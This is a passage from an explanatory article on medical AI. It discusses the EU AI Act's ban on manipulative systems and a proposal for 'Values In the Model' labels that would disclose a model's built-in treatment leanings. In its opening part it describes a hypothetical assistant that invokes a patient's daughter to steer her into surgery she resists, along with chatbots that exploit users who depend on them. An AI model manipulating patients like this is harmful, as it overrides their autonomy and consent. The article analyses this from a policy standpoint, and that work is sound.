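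An assistant that mentioned Nora's daughter whenever Nora hesitated might qualify. But its developer could argue that surgery did Nora no harm because it gave her the better chance of survival. Nora would then have to argue that losing her voice against her wishes was sufficient harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Someone who merely depends on a chatbot's approval, like the users targeted in Williams and colleagues' experiment, may fit none of these categories.

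The Act's preamble allows proper medical treatment, such as psychological therapy the patient has consented to, so an assistant could still help her overcome a fear of injections. To enforce the ban against a system that manipulates only a few patients, regulators would need paired conversations like those described earlier.

### Labels for built-in values

Most leanings in medical AI are too mild for the ban to cover. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has proposed disclosing them through "Values In the Model" labels, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. Basu compares these labels to nutrition labels on food.

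*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physiotherapy. Both recommendations are defensible, and the patient can't tell that money influenced either. Campos and colleagues also fear that insurers or health systems could train LLMs and require clinicians to follow them.

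The label would have two main parts. In the first, the developer would disclose any viewpoint it deliberately built into the system, for example by training it to recommend more procedures. The second would report how the system behaved in test cases where values conflict. It might show that the system favours aggressive treatment, or puts preventing harm before autonomy, and that its choices match those of most insurers but not of most patients. The label would separate decisions about money and resources from decisions about what is best for one patient.

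In one test case, a young woman in hospital with heart problems caused by anorexia refuses food supplements. When clinicians were asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen LLMs also disagreed. The label would show which answer a system tends to give, without marking either as correct.

The cases that Chandak and colleagues wrote could be a starting point, but relabelling the options changed some LLMs' apparent priorities, so a model's published label should include who labelled the options. One label per model would also be too crude. Basu found that GPT-5.2 leaned further towards aggressive treatment in the heart case than in the cancer case, so its average rating would not describe its leaning in either case.

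It is unclear who would run the scheme. According to the proposal, no existing organisation has all the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The proposal grew out of a 2025 conference whose supporters, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. Their support doesn't discredit the idea, but companies that sell AI to hospitals should not control the tests. The tests would also need new cases regularly, because the old ones may end up in developers' training data.

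Nobody has shown that the labels would change patients' decisions or protect them from steering. A patient who reads that a system leans towards surgery still doesn't know whether it would have recommended surgery to her without that leaning, though the label might usefully prompt her to ask for a second opinion. The label would have to describe the system she is using, because a hospital can change a model's priorities with a few lines of instructions, such as an order to keep costs down. Each hospital would therefore need to test its own version and retest it whenever it changed the instructions.
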